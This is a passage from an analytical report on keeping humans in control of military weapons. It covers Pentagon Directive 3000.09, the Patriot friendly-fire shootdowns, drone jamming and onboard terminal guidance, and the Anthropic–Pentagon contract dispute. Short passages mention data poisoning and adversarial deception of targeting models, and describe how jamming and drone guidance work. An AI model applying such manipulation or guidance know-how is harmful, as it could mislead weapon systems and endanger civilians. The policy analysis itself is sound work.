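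Another provision comes closer to requiring oversight by design. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a period, an area and other limits that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. This is a fail-closed rule, but it only enforces the limits. The weapon can operate without the operator within those limits, and a commander may set them broadly.

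The directive also calls for mechanisms to prevent tampering. These address interference by unauthorised people, but the person most likely to remove an operator's role is an official with the authority to do so.

### The senior review

Autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

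The officials verify seven things at each stage. Before development, they check, among other things, that the design includes what people need to exercise judgment, that it accounts for risks to non-targets, and that there are plans for testing. Before fielding, they check that the controls, training and doctrine have proved adequate for people to exercise that judgment and that lawyers have completed their review.

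None of the 14 items concerns how hard it would be to remove the operator later. A drone that cannot fire without a code from its operator and one that can fire without the operator after someone changes a setting could both meet all 14. The closest item requires a way to monitor changes in a weapon's environment, data or use that could contribute to failures.

The directive's rules on modifying weapons cover the later removal of human oversight. A semi-autonomous weapon that the Pentagon modifies to act autonomously needs the senior review, unless an exemption applies. An approved autonomous weapon needs another senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. Commanders in the field need approval to use or modify weapons in ways that fall outside the exempt categories. An update that deleted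 the hypothetical drone's confirmation step would therefore normally require a senior review, a legal review and new tests.

These triggers are more specific than anything in Article 36. But department officials decide whether a change is big enough to require review, and no physical obstacle, such as a code lock, would stop a commander from ignoring the rule.

The rules also depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is "intended" to act autonomously. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that militaries field them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A military might therefore be able to end the human's role in such a weapon without re-engineering it.

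### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Besides semi-autonomous weapons, three categories are exempt from the senior review:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic interference.

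All three exemptions allow the weapon to select only "materiel" (equipment) targets. The first covers automatic modes in air-defence systems that have been in service for decades. The exemptions remove only the senior review, so the rules on design, testing and legal review still apply.

The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. Breaking Defense reported that the exemption for unmanned vehicles was new. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the publication that he thought much depended on the word "defending". Almost any weapon on a drone deep in enemy territory could count as self-defence. Enemy tanks also count as equipment, although they usually have people inside.

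The revision also allowed a defensive weapon and its supervisor to be in different places, connected by a network. Breaking Defense interprets this to mean that the weapon may still fire if the network fails and the supervisor can no longer see anything or give orders. That reading is open to challenge, because an operator-supervised weapon must by definition let operators intervene. But the definition is again about how the weapon is designed, so a weapon designed with a working stop command may still qualify when the command can't reach it.

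In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who conduct it. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The weapon must still meet the design rule and pass a legal review, but no senior official outside the programme has to confirm that it does.

Until recently the Pentagon could issue a waiver without telling Congress. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* now requires it to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice can have a classified annex, so the public may learn little. Two earlier laws listed by the Congressional Research Service require notice within 30 days of any change to the directive and a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval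 and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In the earlier inequality, these laws raise p, the chance that someone notices, but only for members of Congress and their staff, and they don't make removing the human any harder or more expensive.

### A review with no public record

In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The outlet suggested that either no programme had combined the features that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver. The first explanation is plausible, given how many existing weapons the exemptions cover and how few autonomous weapons had reached formal development. The directive does not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments, according to Michael Horowitz, the official who led the 2023 revision. But it defines "fielding" to include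 prototypes in operational use, so a programme can't skip the second stage of the review by calling its weapon experimental.

After revising Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon stopped answering questions about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* quotes a senior official who said in August 2023 that the department had started the new process but that the details were classified. In September a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed by March 2026 whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

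Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weapons the officials have reviewed, or whether they have ever rejected one or required a stronger role for the operator. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a description of a weapon's limits would help an enemy. The Pentagon could publish yearly totals of reviews, rejections and waivers without revealing which weapons they concerned.

### The order to rewrite the directive

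On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(a) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Previously, the defence department's general rules required it to reissue, update or cancel the directive only once every ten years.

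The memorandum does not specify what should happen to the rule on human judgment. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A weapon that fires while a person watches could meet that definition, and perhaps so could one that the military corrects only after a bad strike. (A separate rule, which affects the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, aims to prevent vendors from disabling systems that the military depends on.)

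The Pentagon had not published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may be late, or it may have issued the directive without publishing it. If it did issue one, the law would still require it to notify the defence committees of the changes. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the new policy may never become public.

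Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) asked how the revised policy would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and whether adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that he wanted answers by 26 June. Gallego also warned that the United States could lose its bases or flight rights in a host country if its weapons killed civilians there. These arguments appeal to the military's own interests. In the earlier inequality, friendly fire clearly counts towards L, the organisation's own losses, whereas harm to foreign civilians weighs less unless it has consequences like those Gallego described.

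The Pentagon's public response made Directive 3000.09 sound stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official describes a policy of "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that, under the directive, a human operator had always been in the loop when the military used autonomous capabilities. But the directive's 2023 text defines weapons that attack without further human input and explains how to get them approved. With that approval, the Pentagon could take the human out of the loop without changing its policy.

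### The Senate's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, which also contains the ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, would write the Pentagon's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give their controllers enough monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

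Manual control offers less protection than it seems to, because it can be present and working with nobody ready to use it, like the stop button in the EU's AI Act. The records might do more to guard against the quiet removal of human oversight, since an investigator could compare them with what the operator did, provided that someone outside the unit reads them. The draft makes the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking that weapons work as expected, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

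The committee's text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, though the two texts may differ in detail. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would tighten some parts of the current policy and loosen others.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rules | The Pentagon | Congress |
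| Who approves a weapon | Three senior officials at each stage | One under secretary, who consults the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding |
| How long approval lasts | Until a substantial change | Three years |
| Rules for exempt weapons | No senior review, but the weapon must still allow appropriate human judgment | No review and no duty to provide for human judgment, though a ban on lethal force without it remains |
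| Waiver | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review | The under secretary can temporarily waive an updated legal review |

The three-year limit is probably the bill's most useful change for keeping a human involved. Under the directive, someone has to recognise that a weapon has changed before a new review begins. A fixed expiry date would trigger a review even if nobody had reported a change, and would also apply to weapons approved in earlier reviews. But a variant "substantially similar" to an approved weapon would count as approved too, which could allow a series of small changes without a new review.

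The bill's treatment of human judgment is less convincing. It sets out two "appropriate levels of human judgment" but defines them by the risk a malfunctioning weapon would pose to people, which is little or none at Level 1 and moderate to high at Level 2. Neither definition specifies what a person has to do. NOTUS found that the Senate's defence bill also failed to explain what human judgment would involve.

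One exception in the bill allows the Pentagon to field a weapon that no human continuously monitors. The defence secretary must first find it safer and more reliable for the task than approved alternatives with continuous supervision. The secretary must then notify the congressional defence committees, any of which can block the exception by objecting within 30 days. The Pentagon could still remove continuous human supervision, but it would have to justify doing so and give people outside the department a chance to stop it. The weakness is that the exception takes effect if no committee objects, even if a committee overlooked the notice.

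In early December 2026, no final text was public and it was still uncertain whether any of this would become law. Under the House version, which is shorter, the Pentagon would have to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but could make more of the decisions itself. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before, mainly because they objected to the war with Iran, so the rules on autonomous weapons could fail for unrelated reasons.

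### Software that only recommends targets

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. A program that only recommends targets to staff may not count as a weapon, however autonomous it is. In that case, whether anyone checks the human's role depends largely on the rules for buying software.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, using scenarios that include the purchase of a targeting AI. Programmes on this pathway go through a planning phase and then an execution phase, in which developers build and deliver the software. The study rates the pathway's coverage of human oversight as "partial". The Pentagon's extensive guidance on responsible AI applies to programme managers, but the pathway does not require an oversight plan and has no fixed checkpoint before the execution phase to verify that the software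 makes meaningful human oversight technically possible. Each programme decides how to put the guidance into practice.

The study analyses rules rather than actual purchases, so it can't show how often programmes leave oversight out. A careful manager may write a detailed oversight plan, but the next manager can drop it without breaking any of the pathway's rules, and a review of the paperwork would find no required document missing.

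The gap between human oversight guaranteed by policy and oversight required by design matters more as software takes over earlier steps in an attack. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security suggests that autonomy may in future lie mainly in a network that connects many weapons. A review of each drone separately could then confirm that an operator approves every shot but miss that software chose all the targets the operator saw.

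### Flexible rules or a statute

The Pentagon argues for flexibility partly on the grounds that no single level of human control suits every weapon. A person may have time to consider a strike on a building but not to approve each shot at a salvo of incoming missiles. Autonomous weapons could also operate where an enemy jams communications, and a strict requirement for human approval would make them useless there. A 2018 US paper argued that automated targeting can be more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, a law requiring an operator's involvement could lead to more deaths.

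Supporters of flexibility also point to how fast the technology changes. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy could be out of date within six months. The Pentagon can revise a directive much faster than Congress can amend a law, whether to add safeguards or to remove them.

Critics think that the directive does too little to restrain the department that wrote it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks. Mary Wareham, who helped found a campaign against such weapons, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a policy of self-restraint" and made autonomous weapons easier to develop. Some people who viewed the revision more favourably agreed that it made development easier. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a long-time advocate of military AI, said that the new directive explained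 how to get a review, which the old one had not. A clear procedure can both encourage careful review and speed up approval, so the disagreement is partly about whether the weapons should exist at all.

The argument for a statute is stronger on the narrower question of who can remove the requirement for human judgment. The defence secretary can rewrite the directive, and the president can order a rewrite with a 90-day deadline. Under a statute, the same change would need a vote in Congress. The Pentagon might still interpret a vague law loosely, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" is about as vague in the Coons–Reed bill as in the directive, so putting the phrase into law would not make it easier to enforce.

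Horowitz's position combines parts of both arguments. He told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a new directive, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He also said the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology. But he thought Congress could make a difference by legislating "the centrality of the human in making the decision about the use of force". Congress could, for example, require a named person to authorise each attack or each limited mission, and leave test methods and technical categories to the Pentagon. Reviewers would then have to determine whether the weapon can fire without that authorisation.

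## Operator consent in Patriot batteries and guided drones

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a mode setting that determines whether it waits for an operator's consent before firing. An attack drone that a pilot steers by video needs no such setting, because it can't find its target without the pilot. Until software can aim the drone, its pilot is harder to remove than the Patriot operator.

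### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its computer classifies them by their flight path and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode therefore moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

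Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. In a nuclear war, missing a warhead would have been far worse than firing at the wrong object. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use this mode.

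Consent therefore depended on policy from the start. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to control each step. The Army considered this a success and came to rely on the mode. In the earlier inequality, the cost of removing the operator's consent (C) was close to zero, and the gain (G) was that Patriot could defend against missiles it otherwise could not. Hawley warned colleagues about the risks in 1992 but "got nowhere".

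### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

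The RAF's inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

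The crew also had little information with which to check what the screen showed. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

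The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that a computer decided to fire. According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile and followed the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", and that its investigators found no negligence. The crew's consent gave the Tornado little protection because they checked the computer's conclusion mainly against the computer's own display.

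Sources disagree about how long the crew had. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than 10 seconds, perhaps because he counts from a different starting point. A minute might have been long enough to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see, but in 10 seconds the crew could have done little except decide whether to believe the screen.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This was meant to give people a second look at each target.

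The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings about two US Navy F/A-18 jets that were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq on 2 April. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

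Hawley's 2017 account of the order differs. He writes that the officer in charge at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

Hawley also maintains that radar interference had created a false track, and that the Patriot missile happened to find the F/A-18 while searching for that false target. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken the jet for a missile, and Hawley described it that way in 2007. His version of the order is plausible, since he led the Army's later work on operator vigilance and the official summary does not explain how the operators went wrong. But the summary describes a deliberate launch, which is hard to reconcile with his account.

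Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile, but Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts may be accurate if senior commanders rejected the board's recommendation.

If Hawley is right about the order, the standby rule did require a human action to fire, but the person who took that action didn't mean to fire. One command had come to mean both "prepare" and "shoot". A separate firing command with no other function would have been a better safeguard.

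### What the Defense Science Board recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But crews used a largely automatic protocol designed for heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile engaged.

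With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, a weapon with a very low error rate can still be dangerous to its own side. US Patriot units mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only 11 targets in the war, so 18 percent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew that knew the 18 percent figure would have had much more reason to question the symbol on the screen.

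The board recommended repairing the identification system, giving air-defence units a better shared picture of the sky, and allowing operators more oversight and control of major actions. This would require new software, displays and training. Hawley's 2007 report quotes the board's full, classified report as calling for "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy". An Army briefing had already advised crews to operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

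The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, had acted more drastically during the war. After the second shootdown, it barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot made no further launches. The coalition could safely make human consent compulsory because, luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

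Operators still lacked skill after regaining their authority. During a later test of new Patriot software, Hawley's team saw crews make similar mistakes far too often. By 2017 the Army had added checks on firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley regards an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice. In a similar error in December 2024, the crew of a US Navy cruiser mistook an F/A-18 for a cruise missile and shot it down. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic.

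### Weapons that need someone to aim

The gunner of a typical wire-guided anti-tank missile keeps a sight on the target throughout the flight. The launcher measures how far the missile has strayed from the line of sight and sends corrections through a wire that unwinds behind the missile. If the gunner looks away, the missile will probably miss.

A first-person-view (FPV) drone depends on a person in much the same way. Its camera sends video to the pilot's goggles, and the pilot steers it into the target, usually by radio. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, as saying that drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes. The figure comes from a politician rather than an independent count, but it gives some idea of how much the war depends on drones.

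| Weapon | What happens without the person | How the person's role can end |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic mode | It doesn't fire | Someone changes the mode |
| Patriot, automatic mode | It fires at targets that meet its criteria | The operator's consent is already unnecessary |
| Wire-guided missile | It probably misses | Engineers replace the guidance system |
| Radio-controlled FPV drone | It probably misses | Engineers add software that can aim |
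| FPV drone with onboard terminal guidance | It continues towards the target that the pilot marked | Engineers add software that can also choose targets |

### How jamming cuts the link

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone uses, so that the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the pilot's commands. In open air, with similar antennas, the relative strength of the two signals at the drone is roughly

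jammer's signal / pilot's signal = (P<sub>J</sub> / P<sub>P</sub>) × (d<sub>P</sub> / d<sub>J</sub>)²

Here P<sub>J</sub> and P<sub>P</sub> are the power of the jammer's and pilot's transmitters, and d<sub>J</sub> and d<sub>P</sub> are their distances from the drone. Suppose the pilot is 5 km away and a jammer of equal power sits on the target, 100 metres ahead of the drone. The pilot is 50 times farther away, so the jammer's signal is 50², or 2,500, times stronger.

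Protecting a vehicle with a small jammer is therefore much easier than jamming a whole front. Hills and buildings also block more of the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The link is most likely to fail in the last few seconds, when the pilot does the final aiming.

One solution is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. The cable carries no radio signal for an enemy to jam, and the pilot keeps control until impact. In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

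Another is onboard terminal guidance, in which a computer on the drone takes over the final approach. A typical system works in four steps:

1. The pilot flies within sight of the target and marks it on the video.
2. The computer stores the appearance of the marked area.
3. In each new video frame, it finds the area that matches best and measures how far this is from the centre of the picture.
4. It steers to reduce that distance until the drone hits, whether or not the radio link still works.

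If the pilot marks a vehicle from 300 metres away and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, the computer steers for 15 seconds. During that time a civilian might walk up to the vehicle, or the software might confuse it with a similar one nearby. The pilot can abort the attack unless jamming has cut the link to the drone.

The pilot has still chosen the target, so such a drone would probably count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Software that searched an area for tanks and recognised them could choose the target too.

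### When a required human stops being necessary

The bank in the invoice example chose to require the clerk's signature, and it can keep requiring it however good the software becomes. The FPV pilot was necessary only because the drone had no other way to aim. A technical limit like this can disappear without anyone deciding to end human oversight, for example when engineers are trying to make a drone hit its target despite jamming.

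In the earlier inequality, L is the whole value of the weapon when the pilot is removed from an ordinary FPV drone. Once a small onboard computer can aim well enough, L falls towards zero, and C becomes the price of the computer and its software. Jamming raises G, the gain from removing the pilot, because each drone that would otherwise miss adds to it. The enemy may also be unable to tell from the outside whether a person or a computer is steering.

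The spread of fibre-optic drones shows that this isn't inevitable. The National Guard used them on a large scale to defeat jamming while leaving the pilot in control. But it probably chose cables because they work, not because they keep a human involved. Cables add weight, limit range and can snag, so it could switch to onboard guidance as that improves. The 70 percent figure covers only one Ukrainian force, and does not show how many drones have terminal guidance or how often they hit.

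### The link as a weakness

For some weapons, a required human link is a vulnerability. A drone that fails closed stops attacking when it loses contact with its pilot, so the enemy can stop it by jamming the link or attacking the pilot. Failing closed works better in a bank, where nobody gains when the clerk is unavailable. Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots". If drones needed no pilots, an army could also launch more of them than it has people to fly.

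Wood (2026), a philosopher, argues that people can stay responsible for a weapon that nobody supervises after launch, provided they set suitable limits beforehand. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or deploy it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. They could also set the types of target it may attack and program it to shut down after an hour.

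Wood compares this to a thermostat, which keeps a room at the temperature someone chose without that person watching it. If the room is too cold for a sick visitor, the person who failed to think of the visitor is at fault. He also points out that armies already use weapons they can't control after release, such as mines and long-range artillery.

This is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't settle whether users could remove the weapon's limits. Wood explicitly assumes that the people deploying the weapon act in good faith. Some of his limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, however its users configure it. Others, such as a one-hour timer or a list of permitted targets, are settings that a commander under pressure could extend. A small battery or fuel tank is a much more reliable time limit than a software timer.

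An essay from the Hoover Institution also locates human control in decisions made before use, about research, design, testing and training. After a plane crash, investigators consult records to find out whose work was inadequate. Armies could do the same with autonomous weapons if they kept good records, but this would establish responsibility only after someone had been hurt.

### Fragile models and rushed operators

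The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made the opposing case in an April 2026 paper. ARI accepts that jammed communications are the strongest argument for autonomy, but argues that no human can stop a weapon that has no communications, and that current AI models are most likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions like those of war.

ARI's example is Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in images. At first, its image-recognition model had representative training data only from the Middle East, so it was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until the developers added images from there. A model can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so the weapon and its users might not detect the error in time. An enemy can cause errors by corrupting the training data or altering the appearance of objects. In one experiment, researchers put pieces of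 tape on a stop sign and made a model classify it as a speed limit sign.

An autonomous weapon doesn't depend on a link that an enemy can jam, but the enemy may try to deceive its software instead. Whether jamming or deception is worse depends on the weapon and its surroundings. A drone that loses its link usually crashes without hitting anything, while one that misidentifies a bus may destroy it.

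Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, thinks that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close combat on the ground. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which all his information pointed to an enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. His mistake makes it hard to argue that human judgment is reliable, and he accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions. The Patriot shootdowns suggest that the sky is less simple than he thinks, at least when thousands of friendly aircraft are flying.

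ARI's other objection is that time pressure worsens automation bias in the people who do remain involved. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September 2026 hearing warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that have to react faster would be exempt. ARI cites research, including a laboratory study of automated driving, to argue that people need at least about three seconds to understand a situation and gain little from more than seven.

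The proposal would make the fastest approvals harder to pass off as oversight, but it would not have prevented the Patriot shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute by the British account, and even Hawley's figure of under 10 seconds could have satisfied a five-second rule. The crew had no reason to doubt the screen. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the officer needed to know that "ready" meant "fire". The rule would not help the pilot of a jammed drone either, because no approval could reach the drone. The commander would have to abandon the attack or waive the rule.

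ARI acknowledges that time alone isn't enough. It also wants developers to document a model's training data, suitable uses and known failures before the Pentagon awards a contract. If this documentation reaches operators, it might do more than the delay to help them recognise when the computer is likely to be wrong.

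## The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI

The Pentagon buys its most capable AI models from private companies, which can set conditions on how the military uses them and so provide a form of oversight from outside the chain of command. Some conditions are only promises in a contract, while others depend on how the company deploys the model, for example by running it on cloud servers where the company's own software can block a request.

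In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, and the Pentagon began removing the company's Claude models from its systems. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's main term and argued that its technical safeguards would protect the same limits better.

### Limits that existed only on paper

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret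 facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. After delivering a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not change the model, shut it down or see what users typed. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. Anthropic might never have found out if officers had used Claude to direct an autonomous weapon.

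Ignoring the limits would therefore have required no re-engineering (C in the earlier inequality) and carried little risk of discovery (p). Yet the Pentagon spent months trying to remove them from the contract. Its officials may have expected the military to keep its agreements, in which case a written limit restrains even a customer nobody is watching. They also objected in principle to a supplier ruling out something the law allows.

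### The "any lawful use" policy

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

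Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's objections in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. Its concern about surveillance was partly legal. AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law does not address, and "any lawful use" would permit them until Congress prohibited them.

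Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none would ever hold a veto over it. If Anthropic did not accept the new term by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the military's contractors, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

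Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael nonetheless sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, each with its own definition of a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

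Michael had given the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. According to press reports in the court record, the executive had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

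Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin traced that distrust to the company's public criticism. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair process and misapplied the law.

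On 25 September a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon under the other law. Anthropic had argued that it had no "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

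| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for national security systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
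| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

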